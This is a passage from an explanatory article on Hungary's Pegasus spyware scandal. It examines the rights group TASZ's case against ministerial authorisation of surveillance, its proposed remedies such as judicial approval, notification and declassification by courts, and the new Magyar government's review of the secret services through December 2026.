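TASZ has better evidence from what it learned about how ministers made their decisions. In 2021 they issued 1,469 permits over 254 working days, or nearly six a day. Telkes thinks a busy minister would deal with the requests on two or three days a week at most, which would mean roughly ten to fourteen thick files on each of those days. Nobody could examine that many closely alongside the rest of a minister's work.

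Varga told the news site Telex in July 2021 that she had entrusted the task of authorising surveillance to her state secretary, Pál Völner. Direkt36 says the law allows a deputy to sign only when the minister is unable to, not as a permanent arrangement. Völner resigned in December 2021 after prosecutors accused him of bribery. According to Telkes, investigators had been tapping Völner's phone, with a judge's permission, while he was authorising surveillance of others.

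More seriously, TASZ found that the minister did not know which technology a service would use. A traditional phone tap records calls from the day it begins, whereas Pegasus can also copy years of stored messages and photographs and turn the phone into a hidden microphone. A minister who approved access to "data in a computer system" might not have realised that the service would be able to do all of this. In *Brejza v. Poland*, a spyware case in Strasbourg, TASZ (2025) argued that even a judge must know the tool's exact technical capabilities. Replacing the minister with a judge would therefore not solve the problem if the judge received the same request.

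### The reply that everything was legal

After the government admitted using Pegasus, Orbán and his interior minister, Sándor Pintér, maintained that all the surveillance was lawful. The government also denied that the European Union had any right to investigate. Daily News Hungary's *Pegasus spyware scandal* reports that Varga refused to meet the European Parliament's committee of inquiry when it visited Budapest in February 2023, on the grounds that national security was a matter for the member states. This argument about who may judge Hungary does not explain why a service needed to watch a particular journalist.

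The government's strongest support came from NAIH, whose *Findings of the investigation of the Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* appeared in English on 16 February 2022. Péterfalvi told the press that the permits were "legitimate and justified" and that the services had used Pegasus only for purposes allowed by law. The services had cited national security risks to justify surveilling the people named in the press. However, NAIH classified many of the details until 2050, so outsiders cannot check how it tested those reasons. Later in 2022, the Strasbourg court held in *Hüttl v. Hungary* that NAIH's powers were not a sufficient safeguard.

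Reports conflict on whether NAIH found everything in order. XpatLoop's *Hungarian Pegasus Spyware Report* (2022) says Péterfalvi saw no problem with Völner signing the permits, but Direkt36 says NAIH found that Varga had delegated the task unlawfully. If Direkt36 is right, the claim that all the surveillance was legal is wrong even under Hungarian law, at least for the permits Völner signed.

NAIH also looked into those who had exposed the surveillance. In March 2023, the police dismissed its criminal complaint over the leaked list. NAIH also investigated Panyi's reporting for four months and concluded that he had violated nobody's rights.

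Prosecutors closed their own investigation in June 2022 because they found no crime. According to Hungarian Politics (2022), they had checked whether the legal conditions for secret surveillance were met, but not what software the services used. The minister had approved the surveillance without knowing what technology the services would use.

TASZ answers that legality under Hungarian law is the problem. It says that "even unlawful surveillance is legal" in Hungary, meaning that the services can violate human rights without breaking national law. It criticises NAIH for checking only whether the services had followed Hungarian rules, not whether those rules were compatible with human rights.

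This is a good answer to the claim that valid permits prove there was no abuse. If a service watched a journalist for political reasons and still obtained a valid permit, the law failed to prevent the abuse. But this assumes that the reasons were political. If the journalist really was a security risk, the same permit would be evidence that the system had worked as intended. Valid permits are compatible with both accounts, so TASZ needs evidence of the services' actual reasons to prove abuse in an individual case. It does not need such evidence to show that the law violates human rights, because the Strasbourg court ruled in 2016 that it did, without finding that anyone had abused it.

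The missing evidence should be in the files, since Telkes writes that each request should explain why the person posed a risk and why milder methods would not have been enough. If the files on TASZ's clients contain no convincing explanation, that would support both the charge of political surveillance and the claim that the minister failed to stop it. On 12 August 2026, Német reported that no details of individual operations had yet come out, and that Panyi was still asking whom the services had watched, on whose orders and why.

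## What would TASZ put in its place, and what has the new government done?

TASZ wants judges to authorise national security surveillance, and to know what technology a service will use before they agree. It also wants people to learn afterwards that a service watched them, and courts to be able to open the files and lift their secrecy. The government of Péter Magyar and his Tisza party, which took office in May 2026, has replaced the heads of the services and begun reviewing their past operations. As of 7 December 2026, the findings were still secret, and the justice minister could apparently still authorise surveillance.

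### Seven problems and their remedies

In May 2026, Remport and Vissy set out TASZ's demands as a list of principles, matching each of seven problems with a remedy. A government would still have to turn these principles into a bill.

| Problem | TASZ's remedy |
|---|---|
| Past abuses remain unexplained | An inquiry, starting with Pegasus, that includes delegates of the courts and perhaps civil society as well as politicians; redress for victims |
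| No court reviews the surveillance, because targets never learn of it | Later notification, and a right to sue without clear proof |
| Classification blocks victims' claims | Courts take over from NAIH the power to review classification |
| A member of the government authorises surveillance | Judges authorise it, with measures to stop them approving everything |
| The authoriser lacks essential information | The authoriser receives everything that bears on how intrusive the surveillance will be |
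| A governing majority can paralyse parliament's National Security Committee | Rules that prevent this |
| Informal groups carry out intelligence work | Only bodies with clear powers under a statute may do it |

Remport and Vissy base the last point on events in the weeks before the 2026 election. They write that groups with no clear legal status were doing some of the surveillance, so nobody could tell who gave the orders or who was responsible. They name no case, but the best-known one from those weeks concerned Tisza. In July 2025 the authorities questioned two IT specialists associated with the party over alleged child abuse material, according to Veridica's *Viktor Orban ar fi folosit serviciile secrete maghiare în scopuri politice*. The police found no such material on their devices, but found signs of an operation to break into Tisza's computer system. The intelligence services had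 put pressure on the police during the investigation, according to documents described in IntelliNews' *‘Orban-Gate’ scandal reveals Hungarian intelligence derailed probe into operation against opposition Tisza*. A rule that only statutory bodies may do intelligence work would make it clearer who is responsible, but it would not stop people who already ignore the law unless prosecutors were willing to charge them.

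The list omits several faults that the Strasbourg court found in 2016. Remport and Vissy do not say how strong the link between a target and a threat must be, whether a request may still cover an unnamed "range of persons", or how often an authoriser may extend a permit. Apart from a stronger National Security Committee, they also propose little that would apply while surveillance is running.

### Would judges refuse more often?

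TASZ does not assume that judges are naturally stricter than ministers, and Hungarian judges approved every request they received in early 2023.

Poland is the main warning that requiring a judge's approval may not be enough to protect privacy. Adam Bodnar, then its justice minister, reported in April 2024 that the Polish services had used Pegasus against 578 people between 2017 and 2022. That total does not separate abuse from legitimate investigations. The services obtained the court consent that Polish law required, but did not tell the judges in their requests that they would use Pegasus. In *Pietrzak and Bychawska-Siniarska and Others v. Poland* (2024), the Strasbourg court found that Poland's surveillance rules violated the right to private life, even though a judge had to approve the surveillance in advance.

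Like the Polish judges, Hungarian ministers did not know which tool a service would use. Lawmakers should therefore treat the demand for full information as at least as important as changing who authorises surveillance. Hungary could meet that demand at once by requiring services to describe in each request what the tool can do. But we can't tell from the Polish case how judges would have decided if they had known about Pegasus. Some might still have approved the requests, because a judge who reads only the service's account has little chance of spotting a false pretext.

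Remport and Vissy suggest combining several measures against automatic approval. Judges would take turns, so that none grew used to the services and their way of thinking. Panels would decide instead of single judges, and regular training would keep the judges informed about surveillance technology and human rights.

All of these have drawbacks. Rotation makes it harder to build expertise, and the Strasbourg court prefers authorisation by a judge who specialises in the field. Panels take more time. At the 2021 level of 1,469 permits a year, the members of three-person panels would have to read files more than 4,400 times in total. The value of training depends on who gives it, and the people who know most about spyware work for the services that want to use it.

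None of these measures gives the judge an opposing view. In an ordinary case the other party points out what is missing from the file, but the target of secret surveillance cannot take part. A lawyer with security clearance could argue against the request on the target's behalf. Remport and Vissy do not propose this, although it would deal more directly with the weakness they describe.

### The case for keeping a minister

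Supporters of ministerial authorisation can appeal to speed, secrecy and political responsibility. Speed is the weakest of these arguments in Hungary, because judges and ministers already work to the same deadline and urgent surveillance need not wait for either.

Secrecy is a more serious concern. Judges in Budapest already read classified requests, so a court can handle them, but TASZ's proposals for rotation and panels would increase the number of readers, and each additional reader makes a leak more likely. Hungary would have to choose between a small group of judges, who might become too close to the services, and a larger group that is harder to vet.

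Political responsibility matters most in foreign intelligence. If a service is caught tapping the phone of an allied country's diplomat, the government has to deal with the consequences. A judge is poorly placed to predict them and does not answer to voters for them. But a minister can be held responsible in practice only if somebody can find out what the minister decided, and in Hungary the permits were secret.

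Under the United Kingdom's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister decides whether to issue an interception warrant for an intelligence service, and a judicial commissioner, who has held high judicial office, must approve it before it takes effect. British officials call this the "double lock". In urgent cases the minister can act first, and the commissioner has three working days to review the decision.

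The commissioner checks whether the surveillance is necessary and proportionate, but applies the principles of judicial review and so still gives weight to the minister's judgment. This protects the target less than a fresh decision by a judge would, but it keeps a politician responsible for the operation while allowing someone independent to stop it. A similar arrangement could suit Hungarian foreign intelligence, and it would probably meet the Strasbourg standard, which requires independent control but does not forbid a minister from taking part.

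Remport and Vissy mention the United Kingdom, along with France and Germany, only as countries where several institutions share oversight of surveillance. They do not discuss whether a minister and a judge could authorise surveillance together.

### Telling people and letting them sue

Even a good authoriser will sometimes be deceived, so TASZ also wants remedies after surveillance has taken place. Remport and Vissy propose that people should learn they were under surveillance once disclosure would no longer harm national security. The services could notify them on their own initiative or on request. In both cases someone would have to examine whether disclosure would still do harm, so a service could not refuse automatically. Remport and Vissy also expect notification to deter abuse, since officials would know that the target might one day find out.

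They do not say who should decide that the danger has passed, or set a deadline. This is a serious gap, because a service that decides alone can postpone the decision forever. Under German law, a service that has not told the target within twelve months of the end of the surveillance needs the consent of an independent body, the G10 Commission, to stay silent for longer.

Some people would never receive a notification, because the secret remains sensitive or because the service concealed the whole operation. TASZ wants them to be able to go to court without clear evidence that a service holds their data. The court could read the complete file, including classified documents, and decide whether there had been an abuse, but the claimant would not necessarily see the file.

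That last concession makes the proposal more realistic because it answers the objection that a foreign spy could sue merely to discover what Hungarian counter-intelligence knows. Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal works in a similar way. Anyone who suspects surveillance can complain to it, and it can examine secret material. When it rejects a complaint, it tells the complainant only that it has made no finding in their favour, which does not reveal whether there was any surveillance. The disadvantage is that claimants cannot correct errors in a file they have never read, and they depend on the judges to ask the questions they would have asked.

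### The classification barrier

At present, a target who wants to use a classified file has two possible routes, and Remport and Vissy regard both as practically closed.

The target can ask for an access permit, which allows the holder to read data that stays classified. The official who classified the data decides whether to grant it. If the file contains evidence of an abuse, that official may have more reason than anyone to refuse.

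The other route is to have the classification lifted, which depends on NAIH. Only NAIH has the power of "secrecy supervision", which means reviewing whether data is lawfully classified. It can start a review only on its own initiative, so a target can write to explain why the secrecy seems unjustified but has no right to make NAIH open a case.

Whether a court can then become involved depends on what NAIH does:

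- If NAIH does not open a procedure, the target cannot take the matter to court.
- If NAIH opens one but leaves the classification in place, the target still cannot go to court.
- If NAIH orders the data to be declassified, the official who classified it can challenge the order in court.

Only the party that wants to keep the secret therefore has access to a judge. TASZ asked NAIH how it had used its power and concluded from the answer that NAIH had never ordered declassification on the ground that secrecy unlawfully restricted someone's rights.

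Remport and Vissy want to transfer this power to the courts, which could then declassify material from unlawful operations. They argue that judges are best suited to weigh national security against individual rights, and that the present rules breach the constitutional right to a court. The Constitutional Court moved in this direction in May 2025, when it required courts to examine whether a service needed to refuse a request for personal data. But the ruling did not give targets a way to challenge the classification.

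A file from an unlawful operation may still contain legitimate secrets, such as the name of an informant or information from a foreign service. The court would need the power to release part of a file, or to declare the surveillance unlawful without publishing the details. TASZ's paper does not address this, and the services would probably raise it first.

### Promises and personnel

Before the election, Tisza promised to investigate the Pegasus scandal and publish every detail, and to disclose politically motivated surveillance ordered since 2010. Remport and Vissy called this a right and necessary first step, but insisted that only comprehensive reform of the law would keep the services out of party politics.

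The new government began by dismissing every director general who had led an intelligence agency under Orbán, according to Panyi (2026), in *Magyar Purges Orbán-Era Spy Chiefs, Names Russia Hybrid Warfare Expert*. It gave strategic oversight of all the services to Péter Buda, a former counter-intelligence officer who had criticised the Orbán government for using the services against its critics. Buda's priorities include removing party politics from the services, and he has promised to leave if the government does not keep to that.

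This may well change how the services behave, but the safeguard depends on one official's willingness to resign. Buda works in the Prime Minister's Office and reports to Péter Tóth, Magyar's national security adviser and former campaign manager. Buda says his team will not take part in operations, but oversight still stays inside the government, and the arrangement does not change who signs the permits.

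### Has the law changed?

In July, Hüttl and Máté Szabó called control of secret surveillance a good measure of how serious the new government was about limiting its own power. They asked for changes to authorisation, supervision during surveillance, and legal protection afterwards. They also wanted the facts about past abuses, including little-publicised cases, to come first so that new rules would respond to what had gone wrong.

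The justice minister was still authorising most national security surveillance when they wrote. On 1 December, TASZ still described the new surveillance rules as future work, and press reports on the government's review the following week mentioned no bill on authorisation. Ministerial authorisation therefore appears to have remained in place through the government's first seven months.

Parliament has the votes to amend the National Security Act, since its majority was large enough to adopt the 17th amendment to the constitution in mid-July. According to OSW, a Warsaw think tank, that amendment covered the presidency, constitutional review, the judiciary and the laws that need a special majority. Waiting for the results of the review would better explain the delay, and it would fit the order that Hüttl and Szabó recommended.

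Two other measures from the same period are easy to confuse with surveillance reform. Népszava's *Interneten is kereshetővé tennék az állambiztonsági iratok egy részét* (2026) describes a government bill of 21 July that would make some of the communist-era secret police files searchable online. The bill would not change how today's services obtain permission for surveillance. A week later parliament created an office to recover public assets. János Bóka, who leads Fidesz's parliamentary group, said the office would be able to tap phones without any outside control, according to Gondola's *Bóka János szerint pártrendőrséget szervez a Tisza* (2026). Bóka is a political opponent with a motive to describe the office in the worst terms, but TASZ's question about who authorises the tapping applies here too.

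### The review and its forty cases

An interim report from the government's review of the services went to parliament at the beginning of December, according to B.T.'s *Magyar* (2026). Magyar presented some of the findings at a press conference on 4 December. The review of the Constitution Protection Office had identified 40 cases that might have legal consequences, and the people watched may have included journalists, influencers and politicians, according to ta3's *Magyar odkryl podozrenia zo zneužívania tajných služieb počas Orbána* (2026). The report also covers operations against Tisza and the planning of a military mission to Chad.

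Three days later, Magyar told parliament that the services had watched him, his relatives, artists and activists without a national security reason (Német, 2026, *Magyar Péter a Parlamentben*). Fidesz denies that it broke the law. András Telkes, a former deputy head of the Information Office, thinks operations against journalists and opposition politicians would have required a political decision (RTL.hu, 2026, *Magyar Péter szerint újságírókat is titkosszolgálati eszközökkel próbáltak lejáratni*).

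The allegations are serious, but Magyar heads the government that carried out the review and is also one of the alleged victims, and outsiders cannot yet check the evidence. At the start of December, Magyar said the report would be public within days. On 7 December he told parliament that there was a strong national security interest in keeping the findings secret for now, and that he hoped the National Security Committee would ask for the harmless parts to be published, according to Vajdaság MA's *Magyar Péter* (2026). The committee was due to discuss the report on 10 December, according to Szántó's *Magyar Péter* (2026).

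Magyar's summary also leaves open whether and how the services obtained permission. He said many operations had no real legal basis, according to Teraz.sk's *Magyar* (2026). This could mean that the minister signed permits without a good reason, which would support TASZ's case against ministerial authorisation. It could also mean that the services never asked for permits, in which case giving the minister's role to a judge would not have stopped them. Some operations may not have needed a permit, since the services can follow people and recruit informants on their own authority.

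It is also unclear how far back the review goes. *Vona Gábor Magyar Péternek* (Karóczkai, 2026) reports that Gábor Vona, a former leader of the Jobbik party, urged the government not to examine only the last two years. A review limited to that period would miss the Pegasus cases that became public in 2021 and fall well short of Tisza's promise to go back to 2010.

The process has also remained under politicians' control so far, although TASZ had asked for judges and possibly civil society to take part. The majority can also still prevent the National Security Committee from meeting by staying away. Its chair, the opposition politician István Apáti, called a meeting for 9 November about the communist-era files, but Tisza's members did not attend and the committee had no quorum, according to ma.hu's *Ügynökakták - Apáti István* (2026). This was a single absence on a different subject, far from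 the obstruction that TASZ described under Fidesz, but the new majority used the same weakness in the rules that TASZ had asked it to remove.

### TASZ's answer in December

TASZ responded on 1 December, before Magyar had given details. According to Magyar Hírlap's *A TASZ szerint az érintetteknek is tudniuk kell, kik és miért figyelték* (2026), TASZ wants the state to tell each victim individually why a service watched them, what data it collected, who had access to it and how they used it. It wants this rather than secrecy or a purely public settling of accounts, and says it should include people who still do not know they were targets. Without this information, victims cannot go to court for compensation or an apology.

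TASZ also asked for public rules on what the government may disclose or withhold. It warned that the process must not turn into political theatre or a reckoning with rivals. Clear rules would help prevent this, because a government that decides case by case can publish what embarrasses its opponents and keep the rest classified.

One of TASZ's examples is István Koczka, a mathematics teacher who could not volunteer during Pope Francis's visit to Budapest because the National Information Centre had labelled him a security risk. His case did not involve Pegasus, and he still does not know the reasons for the label. The centre cannot request phone tapping or secret searches, so a judge who authorised those methods might never have seen his case. A right to learn the reasons would have been more useful to him than judicial authorisation.

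After the new government took office, Szabolcs Panyi, a journalist and TASZ client, asked the Constitution Protection Office and the Information Office who had watched him, on whose orders, how and why. According to TASZ's statement, neither office had replied.
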